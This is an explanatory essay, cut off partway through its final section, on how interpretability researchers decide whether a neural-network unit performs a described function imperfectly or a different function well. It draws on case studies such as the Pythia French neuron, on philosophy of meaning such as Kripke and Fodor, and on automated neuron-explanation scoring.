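# Is a neural network unit doing X badly or doing X′ well? How to choose between two readings of an imperfect explanation

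## What does it mean to say what a unit does?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look at the numbers inside the network, divide it into small parts and try to say in ordinary words what each part does. One part might "detect French text"; another might "copy a name that appeared earlier". These descriptions seldom fit everything the part does. The French detector, for example, misses some French sentences and responds to an occasional English one. It may be detecting French badly, or it may be doing a similar job well, one that is harder to put into words.

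A researcher who settles on "detects French, badly" has a reason to stop investigating, because on that reading any behavior the description doesn't explain is noise. If the researcher suspects that the unit does another job, the unexplained behavior is the best clue to what that job is and therefore worth studying. The choice also matters to anyone who later relies on the description, for instance to predict how the model will handle an untested kind of text.

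### Neurons, attention heads and latents

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs at each position a probability for every token that could come next. For each position it keeps a vector h, a long list of numbers. In each layer, components compute something from h and add the result back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position and often supply factual knowledge.

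Neurons are the parts of an MLP. Each neuron computes a single number,

a = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of input weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns negative values into zero or something close to it. The number a is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a second list of weights, its output weights, by a and adds the result to h. So there are two things to find out about a neuron: which inputs make a large, and what a large a does to the model's prediction. Most short descriptions cover only the inputs.

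An attention head has a more complicated output. For the current token it computes a "query", and for that token and every earlier one a "key" and a "value", all of them vectors. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the share of that position's value in what the head adds to h. A description of a head therefore has to cover where the head attends and also what it carries over. (Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, are the best-known example.)

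Latents come from outside the model. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the vector h as a sum of fixed directions from a large dictionary,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

and the training penalises it for using more than a few directions at once. Each direction d, together with its coefficient f, is a latent, and f is the latent's activation.

Neurons, heads and latents are all units because each gets its own description. A unit "fires" when its activation is high.

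### From the strongest inputs to a description

To describe a unit, a researcher usually runs the model over a large body of text, records the unit's activation at every token, and reads the twenty or so tokens with the highest activations in their contexts. If all of them are French, the description becomes "French". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses the faults of this method and treats the resulting description as a hypothesis whose predictions still have to be tested.

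One fault of describing a unit by its top examples is that they depend on the text searched. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron in the second layer of a small model over 300 million tokens and found that it fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". On a larger corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have had a neat description that missed the neuron's other responses.

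The list also leaves out inputs on which the unit fires weakly or not at all, and this gap matters more when choosing between a job done badly and another job done well. If a supposed French detector doesn't fire on some French sentences, those sentences will never appear in the list, however many there are. Top examples can suggest a description of the unit, but we can't tell from them how often the unit fails to fire on inputs that fit the description.

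Averages over the whole vocabulary do somewhat better. Gurnee and colleagues had found several neurons that fire on the names of particular kinds of athlete, and then computed each neuron's average activation for every token. Most of the neurons responded to anything related to a particular sport, including athletes' names. The apparent hockey-player neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. Under its new description, each neuron was a fairly good detector of something related to athletes rather than a sloppy detector of athletes themselves.

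From here on, a description counts as an explanation when it is definite enough to predict the unit's activation or effect on inputs the researcher has not yet looked at. "French" is not quite definite enough, because it leaves open whether French surnames count, or the full stop at the end of a French sentence, or the word "restaurant".

### An invented French unit

In this invented example, a researcher studies a unit using a sample of 10,000 tokens, each a whole word, of which 1,000 are French and the rest English. The explanation, X, is that the unit detects French, so its activation should be 1 on French words and 0 on all others. The researcher counts the unit as firing when its activation exceeds 0.5.

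The unit fires on 850 of the French words and on 50 English ones. An exception is an input on which the unit does not do what X predicts, so there are 150 misses on French words and 50 extra firings on English words, or 200 exceptions in total. The residual is the actual activation minus the predicted one, which makes it a finer measure. A French word with an activation of 0.2 has a residual of −0.8, and an English word with an activation of 0.7 has a residual of +0.7. An ordinary French word with an activation of 0.9 is not an exception, but it still has a residual of −0.1.

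Raw agreement would overstate how well X fits the unit. The unit agrees with X on 98% of the tokens, but a unit that never fired would agree on 90%, because most of the sample is English. Researchers therefore use two other figures. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall on tokens the explanation picks out, here 850 out of 900, or 94.4%. Recall is the share of those picked-out tokens on which the unit fires, here 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. Read as X, the unit is a decent detector of French that misses about one French token in seven.

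Now suppose the researcher reads the 200 exceptions. Of the 150 misses, 140 are French words right before a switch to English. Of the 50 extra firings, 40 are on English words that introduce a French quotation, such as "said" in *she said "bonsoir"*. This suggests another job, X′, which is to predict that the next word will be French. If the unit is doing X′, it was right not to fire on those 140 French words and right to fire on those 40 English words, so only 20 exceptions remain.

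| | X: this word is French | X′: the next word will be French |
|---|---|---|
| Words on which the unit should fire | 1,000 | 900 |
| Firings on those words | 850 | 890 |
| Misses | 150 | 10 |
| Extra firings | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 94.4% | 98.9% |
| Recall | 85% | 98.9% |
| Exceptions | 200 | 20 |

(The sample consists of short snippets, a hundred of which open in French, and that is why it holds more switches out of French than into it. A real unit would also have to foresee the switches from the words before them, and would hardly do so well.)

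The activations are the same in both columns. Only the standard for judging them changes, and the number of mistakes changes with it. X′ fits this sample better, but the researcher found X′ by studying the exceptions it accounts for, so a fresh sample would be a fairer test.

Precision and recall also suggest where to look for an X′. Gurnee and colleagues point out that high recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something broader than the proposed feature, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French in general. They found neurons of both kinds in the largest model they studied. One fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

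The invented unit shows the limits of that guidance. Its precision is higher than its recall, so a researcher following the guidance would look for a narrower category of French word. But "the next word will be French" is the same category as "this word is French" shifted by one word, so it is neither narrower nor broader. The researcher could not discover this shift from the two percentages, but could from where the exceptions fall in the text.

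Both figures also depend on the sample. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers by comparing title tokens with randomly drawn tokens from elsewhere. One neuron scored above 0.95 on F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. But by raw count, fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among ordinary tokens that few appeared in the comparison sample. "Titles and headings" is an X′ that could not have been identified from the F1 score alone.

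### The French neuron

The same paper describes a real unit, and people have asked whether it detects French. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia language models, made by the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the models on text from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, and averaged each neuron's activation over each sequence. Then they trained classifiers to recognise a sequence's language from those averages. Some classifiers could use only one neuron, and for French that was enough to do well.

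Averaging a neuron's activation over a sequence does not distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, because every French sequence contains nouns. The researchers therefore also recorded the activation at each token, and found that the neuron was active in French and largely inactive elsewhere. They also compared activations for the same token in different contexts. Many strings occur in more than one language ("die" is a verb in English and an article in German), and the comparison led them to think that one use of such neurons is to distinguish between these meanings. A similar neuron for the programming language Go fires on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in code in other languages.

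Their last piece of evidence is an ablation, which replaces a unit's output with something uninformative to see what the model does worse without it. They fixed the neuron's activation at zero and measured how much the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss rose by 8% on the average French sequence. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages hardly rose.

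This is good evidence that the neuron is strongly related to French. It fires on French text and the model uses its output there, and many units have confident labels based on less evidence. But the ablation shows only that the neuron's output is useful on French text. Ablating any neuron with a specialised job within French would give much the same result.

Gurnee and colleagues thought the neuron seemed to represent only one feature, but said that proving this would be extremely difficult. One would have to define what counts as French, then search billions of tokens for places where the neuron departs from that definition, because any random sample would miss sufficiently rare exceptions. They already knew that the neuron also fires on French names, and on words closely associated with France, in text that is not French. They thought such exceptions confirm the neuron's main role and show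 how poorly human categories match a network's own.

Those exceptions may not be errors. The same paper suggests in an appendix that a model may treat a subtle feature such as "this text is in French" as a matter of degree, closer to a probability built up from many small clues. If the neuron tracks such a probability, some activation on "François" in an English sentence is correct, since a French name makes French text a little more likely. Mild activation there would fit this reading, but activation as strong as in the middle of a French speech would need another explanation.

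### The dispute over it

The neuron came up again in December 2023 in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). Neel Nanda, who had supervised most of the work on the French neuron, cited it as a sign that language models have real structure that people can understand. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were not convinced.

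Shlegeris doubted that the French neuron was a French neuron. He suggested that it might do something inexplicable and happen to do it only on French text. His objection relies on the difference between when a unit fires and what it does. Suppose a neuron distinguishes two senses of a French preposition, with moderately high activation throughout French text and higher activation for one of the senses. Its top examples would all be French, a classifier could use it to identify French sequences, and zeroing it would hurt the model only on French. It would pass every test described above, but "detects French" would leave out its role in distinguishing the two senses.

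Greenblatt wrote that a great many neurons may look roughly like French neurons, and that they cannot all be doing the same thing. Each probably does something more specific, in which case much of a neuron's value to the model would lie in the residual, the difference between what "French" predicts and what the neuron does. He cited feature splitting, which researchers at Anthropic had described that autumn. When they trained a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary, a latent that had seemed to stand for one thing was replaced by several narrower ones.

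"Cannot all be doing the same thing" is a little too strong. Several neurons could carry the same signal and add up to a stronger or less noisy one. Gurnee and colleagues considered this kind of redundancy when they found that deleting single neurons for facts about people made very little difference. But other results in their paper tend to support Greenblatt's view. They describe how a larger model can replace one coarse neuron for words in capital letters with separate neurons for different reasons a word might be capitalized, such as abbreviations, constants in Python code, and shouting online. Between their smallest and largest models, the damage from removing one French neuron also shrank about forty-fold, while the number of neurons grew about forty-four-fold. One would expect this if the larger model spread the work across more neurons, but it does not show whether those neurons are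 copies of one another or do different jobs.

Nanda agreed with all of this. He said that he and his co-authors had not tried very hard to establish that the neuron fires only on French. They had studied it on Europarl, not on the Pile, the much more varied text on which the Pythia models were trained. He thought the neuron likely had a more nuanced role than detecting French, and added that there were several French neurons, some far more important than others. He had meant it as an example of "more structure than a random model would have". Greenblatt accepted that point but replied that the field needed much higher standards.

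The two sides were closer than the exchange at first suggests. Neither side denied that the neuron has to do with French or claimed that "detects French" was the whole story. They disagreed about how much the unexplained part should count against the description, and settling that requires knowing what the unexplained part contains. Greenblatt predicted that it holds much of the neuron's value. He noted that one could measure, with some complications, how much of a unit's usefulness an explanation captures, but the dialogue doesn't include such a measurement for this neuron.

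Nanda's remark about Europarl weakens the original description more than its modest tone suggests, because a corpus can favour X by leaving out the cases where X and X′ differ. Gurnee and colleagues themselves warn that a test of this kind is only as good as its negative examples. If it compares politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will pass as a neuron for politicians. Europarl's negative examples are parliamentary speech in other European languages. Each sequence is also in a single language, so switches in mid-sentence should be rare. The invented unit of the previous pages would have looked like an almost perfect detector of French there, because "this word is French" and "the next word will be French" agree nearly everywhere in a text that rarely changes language.

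### One odd job or several unrelated ones

A description can also fail because the unit does more than one thing. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it activates for exactly one. The neuron that fires on "prime factors" and on fragments of German words responds to unrelated things in this way. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. The neuron must have large activations for two distinct concepts, and changing those activations must alter the model's behaviour with respect to both. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions has to let them overlap, so some neurons respond to more than one.

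A polysemantic unit needs a list, such as "French, or chess notation", while a unit with a single unfamiliar job needs a better definition. The exceptions often help show which kind of unit it is. If the invented unit's 50 extra firings had fallen on chess notation, the researcher would naturally have concluded that it had a second job. They fell instead on words that lead into French, which suggests that the job still concerns French. Adding chess to the list would also leave the 150 missed French words unexplained, because a second job gives a unit more occasions to fire but doesn't by itself explain why it fails to fire on French.

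The line between the two is not always sharp. Gurnee and colleagues concede that it depends partly on what one is willing to count as a single feature. For example, a network can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and some of its neurons may then respond to the sum x + y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find that such a neuron fires when either is large, and might conclude that it responds to two features. It responds to one, the sum, which is easy to describe once someone thinks of adding x and y. Barez and colleagues allow for harder cases, since their definition of a concept does not require a natural human description. If a unit tracks a concept of that kind, its firings may look like a jumble, and a researcher may call it polysemantic only because nobody has thought of the right X′.

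## What would make a unit's output a mistake?

Calling a unit's output a mistake means comparing it with what the unit should have output, which a record of its activations doesn't include.

Another invented unit tracks brackets in computer code. At each token, its activation equals the number of brackets currently open, up to a maximum of 8, so it is still 8 when eleven are open. We could describe the unit as counting open brackets and failing in deeply nested code (X), or as outputting the number of open brackets or 8, whichever is smaller, without ever making a mistake (X′).

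Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an input x, X(x) for the activation that X predicts, and r(x) for the residual. Then

a(x) = X(x) + r(x).

With eleven brackets open, this gives 8 = 11 − 3. If X′(x) is defined as the whole right-hand side, X′ fits every activation and no error remains. This redefinition works for any unit and any X. For example, the equation would still hold if someone called the bracket unit a French detector with an enormous residual.

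More data can show that an X′ predicts the wrong activation on some inputs. But a researcher who knew the bracket unit's activation on every possible input would still have to decide whether stopping at 8 is a fault.

### Plus and quus

Philosophers know this problem from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In Verheggen's version, from *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a sceptic meets someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now answers 68 + 57 with 125. The sceptic asks how this person knows that "+" used to mean plus. Perhaps it meant quus, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum fits both functions, but if "+" meant quus, the answer that agrees with past usage is 5.

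"The number of open brackets or 8, whichever is smaller" is a kind of quus. Unlike Kripke's sceptic, a researcher with a network can feed in the new case and see what it returns. But if an adding network returns 5 for 68 + 57, it could be computing quus correctly or addition incorrectly.

Kripke considered the reply that a person means whichever function matches the answers they are disposed to give. He objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, for instance by forgetting to carry when they add. If a person's answers define the function, no answer can be wrong. Likewise, if we define a unit's job by the full table of its activations, none of its activations can be a mistake.

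Miller stresses in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* that the sceptic denies that any fact makes it true that someone means addition, which is a stronger claim than that we can't know what they mean. Kripke's response accepts this conclusion and relies on other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that, on this view, we may assert that a speaker means green by "green" if her use agrees with ours in enough cases. A neuron has no fellow speakers. The closest equivalent is agreement with researchers' use of the word "bracket", and the researchers themselves chose to judge the neuron by that word.

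### Horses, cows and frogs

Jerry Fodor met this problem when he asked what gives a mental state its meaning. On the simplest causal theory, a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause the symbol for horse, but so do cows on dark nights. The theory then implies that the symbol means "horse, or cow on a dark night", and that a person who takes a cow for a horse on a dark night has made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the problem's best-known name, the disjunction problem, comes from a 1984 paper by Fodor.

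*Covariance II*, Robert Cummins's chapter on Fodor, distinguishes two problems. Some things that are not cats cause the symbol for cat, like a unit's extra firings, and some cats fail to cause it, like a unit's misses. A theory that determines a symbol's meaning from its causes treats neither as a mistake, because it widens the meaning to include the non-cats and narrows it (to "cat in good light", say) to exclude the missed cats.

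Fodor's answer was that cows set off the horse symbol only because horses do, and not the other way round. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too. But if a person learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, horses would still set it off. Fodor used "robustness", as Lancaster University's *Fodor* notes, to mean that a symbol keeps its meaning even though other things sometimes cause it. He explained robustness by this one-way dependence.

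Researchers could try the experiment on a network by editing the weights until a unit no longer fires on French text, then checking whether it still fires on French names in English text. But many different edits would remove the first response, and only some of them would also remove the second, so the answer might depend on the edit. The proposal also doesn't help with misses, because when a unit fails to fire, there is no second cause to remove.

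Other answers appeal to what a state is for, and their standard example is a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond strongly to small, dark, moving objects. In a pond such objects are mostly flies, and people came to call the fibres fly detectors. A frog will also snap at a moving pellet. Teleosemantics looks to natural selection for the standard that would make this an error. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) attributes the theory to Ruth Millikan, with later work by David Papineau and Karen Neander.

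Its supporters disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it caught something to eat, so the signal means roughly "frog food" and the pellet triggers it in error. Neander looks at the mechanism that produces the signal. The eye evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, and the pellet is one, so the eye has worked properly. Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but a cell that indicated small dark things thereby also indicated flies, so its function alone does not settle which of the two it represents. He appealed to learning to decide. When an animal learns new signs of the same thing, what sets off the state changes but the thing signified does not, and that thing is what the state represents.

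The people in this dispute share the same record of the frog's nerve firing but apply different standards to it. The dispute continues. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how four disciplines use the word "representation", cites the 1959 paper next to a 2024 paper by Millikan on the frogs.

In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts that theories of this kind can single out one precise meaning. A mental state that bears some relation to cows also bears that relation to undetached parts of cows. This matters less for interpretability than it may seem, because two descriptions that agree on every input also predict the same activations. X and X′ disagree on some inputs, and a standard of error could help choose between them there.

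### What training rewarded

Training is the closest thing to natural selection in a network's past. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, both are stabilising processes, which help to explain why systems come to have representations that serve a task. Training also has an advantage over evolution as a standard for judging mistakes. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that a machine-learning model's task is easier to specify than an animal's, because engineers write down the objective.

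For a whole language model this works well. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next. But training doesn't set a separate objective for each unit. When an optimiser adjusts a weight w that feeds into a unit with activation a, it follows

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂w),

summed over the positions in a batch of text, where L is the loss. The factor ∂L/∂a measures how the loss would change if the activation were slightly higher. It is tempting to take this as the missing standard and to say that the unit fired too strongly wherever the factor is positive and too weakly wherever it is negative.

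But the factor depends on every other weight in the network at that moment. Changing a later layer can turn the same activation from too high to too low. The factor also depends on which word happened to come next, so an unlikely word can push the unit away from an activation that was the best possible given the text so far. Once training has settled, these pushes cancel out on average but aren't zero at each position. Training therefore ensures, at most, that no small change to the unit's weights alone would lower the average loss. The bracket unit could satisfy that condition either as a counter that fails above 8 or as a unit that does the smaller job perfectly.

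Other units can also make up for its limit. If a second unit starts firing at the ninth open bracket, the pair counts correctly, and training creates no pressure to repair the first. And if the training text hardly ever nested brackets more than eight deep, training rewarded both counting and counting up to eight. The two differ only on deeper nesting, where there was almost nothing to reward, just as plus and quus differ only on sums the person had never done.

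Harding also points out that developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it on other objectives. If a unit responds to insults, the first stage rewarded it for helping to predict insults, but the second may have rewarded it for helping to avoid them. Anyone who judges the unit by its training therefore has to say which stage counts.

A standard based on history also has an odd consequence for two files with identical weights, one produced by training and the other by chance. Their units would behave identically, yet only those in the first file could make mistakes. Philosophers discuss the same problem through "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that lightning assembles by chance. Classical teleosemantics denies that the duplicate's states mean anything, since they have no evolutionary past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which brings the case to machine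 learning, reports that Shea accepts a milder version, on which a newly made Swampman does not yet have settled content. For someone who wants to predict how the model will behave, the difference between the two files doesn't matter. The training history is still useful evidence, because a researcher who knows what the training text contained can guess where a unit's behaviour is likely to change.

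Training may not be able to serve as a standard on its own. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* argues that selection can determine the content of a state only in a system that already makes organised use of that state. At the start of training, a network's later layers have random weights, so there is no organised use yet that a unit's output could serve well or badly.

### How later layers use the output

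Suppose a later layer uses the bracket unit to set the number of closing brackets the model writes. If the model writes eight where the code needs eleven, then the activation of 8 stood for eight and was wrong. Suppose instead that whenever the activation reaches 8, the later layer relies on another mechanism that searches back through the text for unmatched brackets. Then an activation of 8 stood for "eight or more" and was right. A third possibility is that later layers respond only to whether the activation is above zero, because they use it only to determine whether a closing bracket is possible. In that case the unit tells the model only whether any bracket is open, which neither X nor X′ describes.

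The unit's activations are the same in all three networks. How each network uses the unit gives a reason to prefer one description, and a researcher can investigate that use.

Harding turns this idea into criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property on some input.

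Each criterion has a test. To show that activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probing classifier on them, much like the classifiers that picked out French text, and check it on inputs outside its training set. To show that the model uses this information, they alter an activation so that such classifiers become less certain about the property, while classifiers for other properties give the same results as before. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For instance, a model continuing "the man with the children" should begin to divide its probability between "is" and "are". If it instead gave "was" a high probability, the output might be worse, but this would not show that the model had been using information about singular and plural.

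The test for misrepresentation starts from an error by the model. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation towards "noun" while changing the rest of its information as little as possible. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word.

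This makes "X, badly" testable, because correcting the unit towards X should improve the model's output. Suppose the bracket unit also ignores brackets inside quotation marks. After `print("("` there are two open brackets, but only one needs closing, and the activation is 1. If the unit's job is to count open brackets, this is an error. The researcher raises the activation to 2, and the model writes one closing bracket too many. The correction made the output worse, so the unit is better described as counting the brackets that still need closing.

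The test is harder to interpret above 8. The researcher can set the activation to 11, but the later layers never received an 11 in training. If the output doesn't improve, those layers may already have treated 8 as "eight or more", or they may be unable to handle the new value.

X and X′ usually overlap heavily, so an intervention aimed at one will also disturb the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites Harding's objection to iterative null space projection, a well-known method that repeatedly deletes the directions in which a simple classifier can detect a property. She argues that it fails to separate the property the researcher has in mind from confounding ones. A model that gets worse after such an operation may have lost X, X′ or both.

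The later layers may be unreliable too. Suppose the model searches back through the text in half the deeply nested passages and writes eight brackets in the other half. Then the later layer uses an output of 8 as "eight or more" half the time and as "eight" the other half. To call either use a misreading, we need a standard for that layer. We could look for one in the layer after it, and so on until we reach the model's output, where the code determines how many brackets were needed. But a wrong output shows only that the model went wrong, not where. The fault may lie in the unit that stops at 8 or in a later layer that doesn't allow for this, and repairing either one would fix the output.

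Philosophers have since disagreed about whether misrepresentation belongs among the criteria. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three criteria and holds that anything that can represent must also be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close relatives of information and use but drops misrepresentation. Harding wants representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but the paper objects that neither label explains anything on its own. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thinks the possibility of misrepresentation is more a test of a theory of meaning than part of what determines a state's meaning.

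Chalmers's point seems right for the choice between X and X′. A unit could in principle be wrong about either open brackets or brackets that need closing, so the possibility of error favours neither reading. The evidence comes from making the correction and watching the output, which is a finer test of use.

### What the researcher wants to know

Harding stipulates the task against which a model succeeds or fails, and does not try to derive it from the model's history. Someone has to choose that task, so the researcher's interests affect what counts as a mistake.

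Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, pose the choice between X and X′ in almost those terms. Their example is a puzzle with two pairs of items, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the items within each pair, then compares the two results. Imagine a network that works like this, except that one particular pair of different items puts it in the state it normally reaches for identical ones, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents those two items as the same. A second algorithm, identical to the first except that it has this exception built in, describes the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation requires interventions on the algorithm and on the network to have matching effects, so under it the network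 strictly implements the second algorithm and not the first.

They conclude that states between input and output can misrepresent only if we are willing to rank some descriptions above others that may be more accurate. That is a real drawback, and they look for something to justify it. One candidate is simplicity. Another is correction. If the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it, the first algorithm acts as an ideal that the network moves towards. This could apply during training, but it applies less well to a finished language model with fixed weights. Such a model may check and revise its answer, but the unit will respond the same way next time.

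Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by its purpose, which is to predict the rest of a system's behaviour from a small sample. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, then fails when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the child's inner state at best stood for sameness within a limited domain. They would narrow the description rather than record an error, although they found it natural to call the network's response to one odd pair an error. The difference seems to be that arrows are a kind of input one can name and expect to meet again. The same is true of brackets beyond the eighth.

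The verdict depends on what the description is for. Somebody who wants to predict how a model completes short scripts can simply say that the unit counts brackets. But the description needs to include the limit if somebody relies on the model to repair machine-written code with twenty levels of nesting. Once researchers have stated the purpose, they can test whether a description serves it.

Someone's purpose in using a unit can't make the unit faulty. A company might want an insult detector, pick a unit that fires on insults, and find that it also fires on sarcasm. The unit is then a poor detector for the company, but the model may work just as well. Saying that the unit mistook sarcasm for an insult helps explain the model's behaviour only if later layers treat the sarcasm as an insult. Of the three standards, use by later layers gives the most useful sense of "mistake" for explaining why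 a model failed, although it sometimes leaves open which part is to blame.

Appealing to use also involves the researcher's choices. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if researchers may redescribe its internal variables however they like. The redescriptions are so contorted that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find them in experiments. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of "implements", but they think a good explanation should also describe the network in terms of variables native to the way it works, because otherwise we can't expect the explanation to hold for new inputs.

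### Units with no single meaning

All of this depends on the unit having one job to do well or badly. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that it does. He argues against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, roughly the view that everything a network represents has its own direction in activation space, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. He accepts that researchers have found many directions that stand for simple things, but objects to concluding from them that everything a network represents works this way.

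Some of his counterexamples are units whose job couldn't be seen from the network's inputs and outputs. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a precise role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might contain something similar. A researcher who labelled such a unit only from the texts that activate it would probably choose the closest phrase and treat whatever didn't fit as error. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* cites a related warning from Chalmers that the catch-all word "feature" hides how many kinds of content there could be, including objects, properties and relations.

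Smith also questions whether one concept is ever a natural unit of meaning. It is unclear, for example, whether "greyhound" is a simpler concept than "dog", or whether a network should have one direction for both. He borrows from Wittgenstein the idea that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere. In small Pythia models, he looked at how sparse autoencoder latents help to handle relative clauses, where the model has to remember whether a noun was singular or plural. Several latents appeared to carry exactly that information, but when he looked at the texts from the whole dataset on which they fired most strongly, many seemed to have a more specific role.

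He reports this in passing, without counts, so it is a reason for suspicion more than a result. A sceptic could reply that each latent may have a single broader job that nobody has yet described. Still, a researcher who described a latent from its strongest examples could wrongly conclude that it does its job badly. They would count many firings on ordinary nouns as errors, although in the relative clauses those firings carried the number of the noun.

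## How far do explanations miss, and is the unit at fault?

A modern network has far more units than people can describe by hand, so researchers use language models to write most of the descriptions. When a description doesn't fit a unit, the unit may be doing X badly or X′ well. But the description may also be poorly written, the test inputs may be mislabelled, or the test may cover too little of what the unit does. Checking for these faults is usually easier than finding an X′, and until someone has checked, nobody knows how many of the exceptions are due to the unit.

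### Explanations written and scored by a model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for this work. They used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 first receives passages of text, together with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. Then, in a separate step, it receives only the explanation and some text, and has to guess the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. If aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ is the guess, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

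r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²).

The score is 1 when the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reports that the vast majority of the 307,200 neuron explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.16 for a sample of 400 of the neurons. OpenAI suggested that explanations may score poorly because a neuron responds to many unrelated things or to a concept that people have no word for. But GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those people wrote, so some of the shortfall came from the explainer.

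### An audit of the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues drew 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They tested each on two sets of sentences. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation.

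On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their explanations, and only half of the inputs they fired on fit the explanations. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the explanation as a predictor of the neuron. The French example treated the neuron as a detector of French, so by its definitions recall was 0.64 and precision 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so the explanations contained some information about their own neurons.

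The high scores came from a small and unusual sample. For each neuron, GPT-4's score used ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", as the explanation predicts. The mistake comes to light only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

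1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

With p at one in a thousand, the wrong half of the explanation would escape notice 99.5% of the time.

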